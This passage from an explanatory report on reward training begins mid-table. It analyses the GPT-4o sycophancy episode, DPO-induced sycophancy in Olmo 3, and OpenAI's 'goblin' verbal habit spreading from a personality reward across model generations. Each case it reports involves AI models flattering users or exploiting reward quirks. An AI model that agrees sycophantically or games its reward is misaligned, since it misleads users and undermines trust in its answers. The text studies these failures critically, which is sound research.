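| 0.4 | 0.3 | 90% |

The policy changes abruptly near the point where the two rewards balance. If two changes each raise the lead by 0.3, either one alone would produce flattery about 5% of the time, but both together would produce it 54% of the time. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that each change had looked beneficial individually. The abrupt change is hard to predict from the weights alone, because their effect depends on the scale of each reward.

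OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that problems with a model's behaviour will be grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

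The episode matches several earlier findings. Judges tend to favour responses that agree with the user, and policy training can greatly enlarge a small bias in the reward. OpenAI's trial also had a weakness like the one Ziegler and colleagues warned about, because users who enjoy agreement would reward it in both the training data and the test. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, too, approval rose while correctness barely changed.

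OpenAI's account is better evidence of what happened than of why. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs data. It also published no reward measurements from the training run, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new weights were the whole cause or overoptimisation of an existing reward contributed. Because thumbs data are ratings of single responses, the episode is not direct evidence about reward models fitted to preference pairs.

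With open models, researchers can examine individual training stages. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often successive versions of Olmo 3 7B agreed with users sycophantically. The rate more than doubled after DPO and remained high after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. About half of the DPO pairs simply treated a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. A GPT model labelled most of the other half.

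Training on the rule-based pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the GPT-labelled pairs alone. Nobody had judged the individual responses in the rule-based pairs, so a preference for agreement can arise without a judge who favours it. DPO can pick up any consistent difference between the two models' responses. The experiment isolates the effect of the data better than OpenAI's account does, but it tested DPO on synthetic preferences, not a mixture of rewards that includes user feedback.

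### Goblins and gremlins

In November 2025, after complaints that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, OpenAI looked for verbal habits in its responses. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and most of it was in responses to users who had chosen an optional personality called "Nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

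The system prompt for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. To find other causes, OpenAI compared responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, as it tended to score the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

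This percentage counts datasets and does not give the size of the advantage in each. The comparison also does not prove that the words themselves raised the score, because responses that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways. A matched test, like the ones Fein and colleagues used for hedging, would add the word to a response and leave everything else unchanged.

The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in responses written without it. Such spread is not surprising, since the same parameters produce both kinds of response, and it can be useful. For example, *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* reports that further training of that model on single requests with complex constraints raised its score on a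 benchmark of longer conversations by 8.3 points.

Developers can also spread a habit by reusing a model's responses as training data. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related habits. At β = 0.1, a score advantage of 0.11 triples the odds of a response containing a given word. If 0.1% of responses contain the word at first, and each new model learns to match the previous model's rate before undergoing the same training, the share reaches 2.6% after three generations. The KL penalty does not prevent this, because each generation's reference policy already uses the word more often than the last.

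OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered the words from its training data. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after the retirement, but mainly because the personality's prompt was gone; the model had already learned the habit. GPT-5.5 never offered the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction against the habit to its coding tool, Codex.

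The episode resembles earlier cases in which optimisation made a minor feature common, such as the lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Christian and colleagues also found reward models that gave extreme scores to particular words, which the models' developers probably did not intend.

OpenAI's evidence is more specific here than in the GPT-4o account, because the company identifies one reward that favoured the words and tracks their spread during training. But it has not published results from a run that left out only this reward, so how much the reward contributed is unknown. OpenAI also does not say how it built the reward. It may have fitted a model to preference pairs, or had a language model score responses against a written description of the personality.
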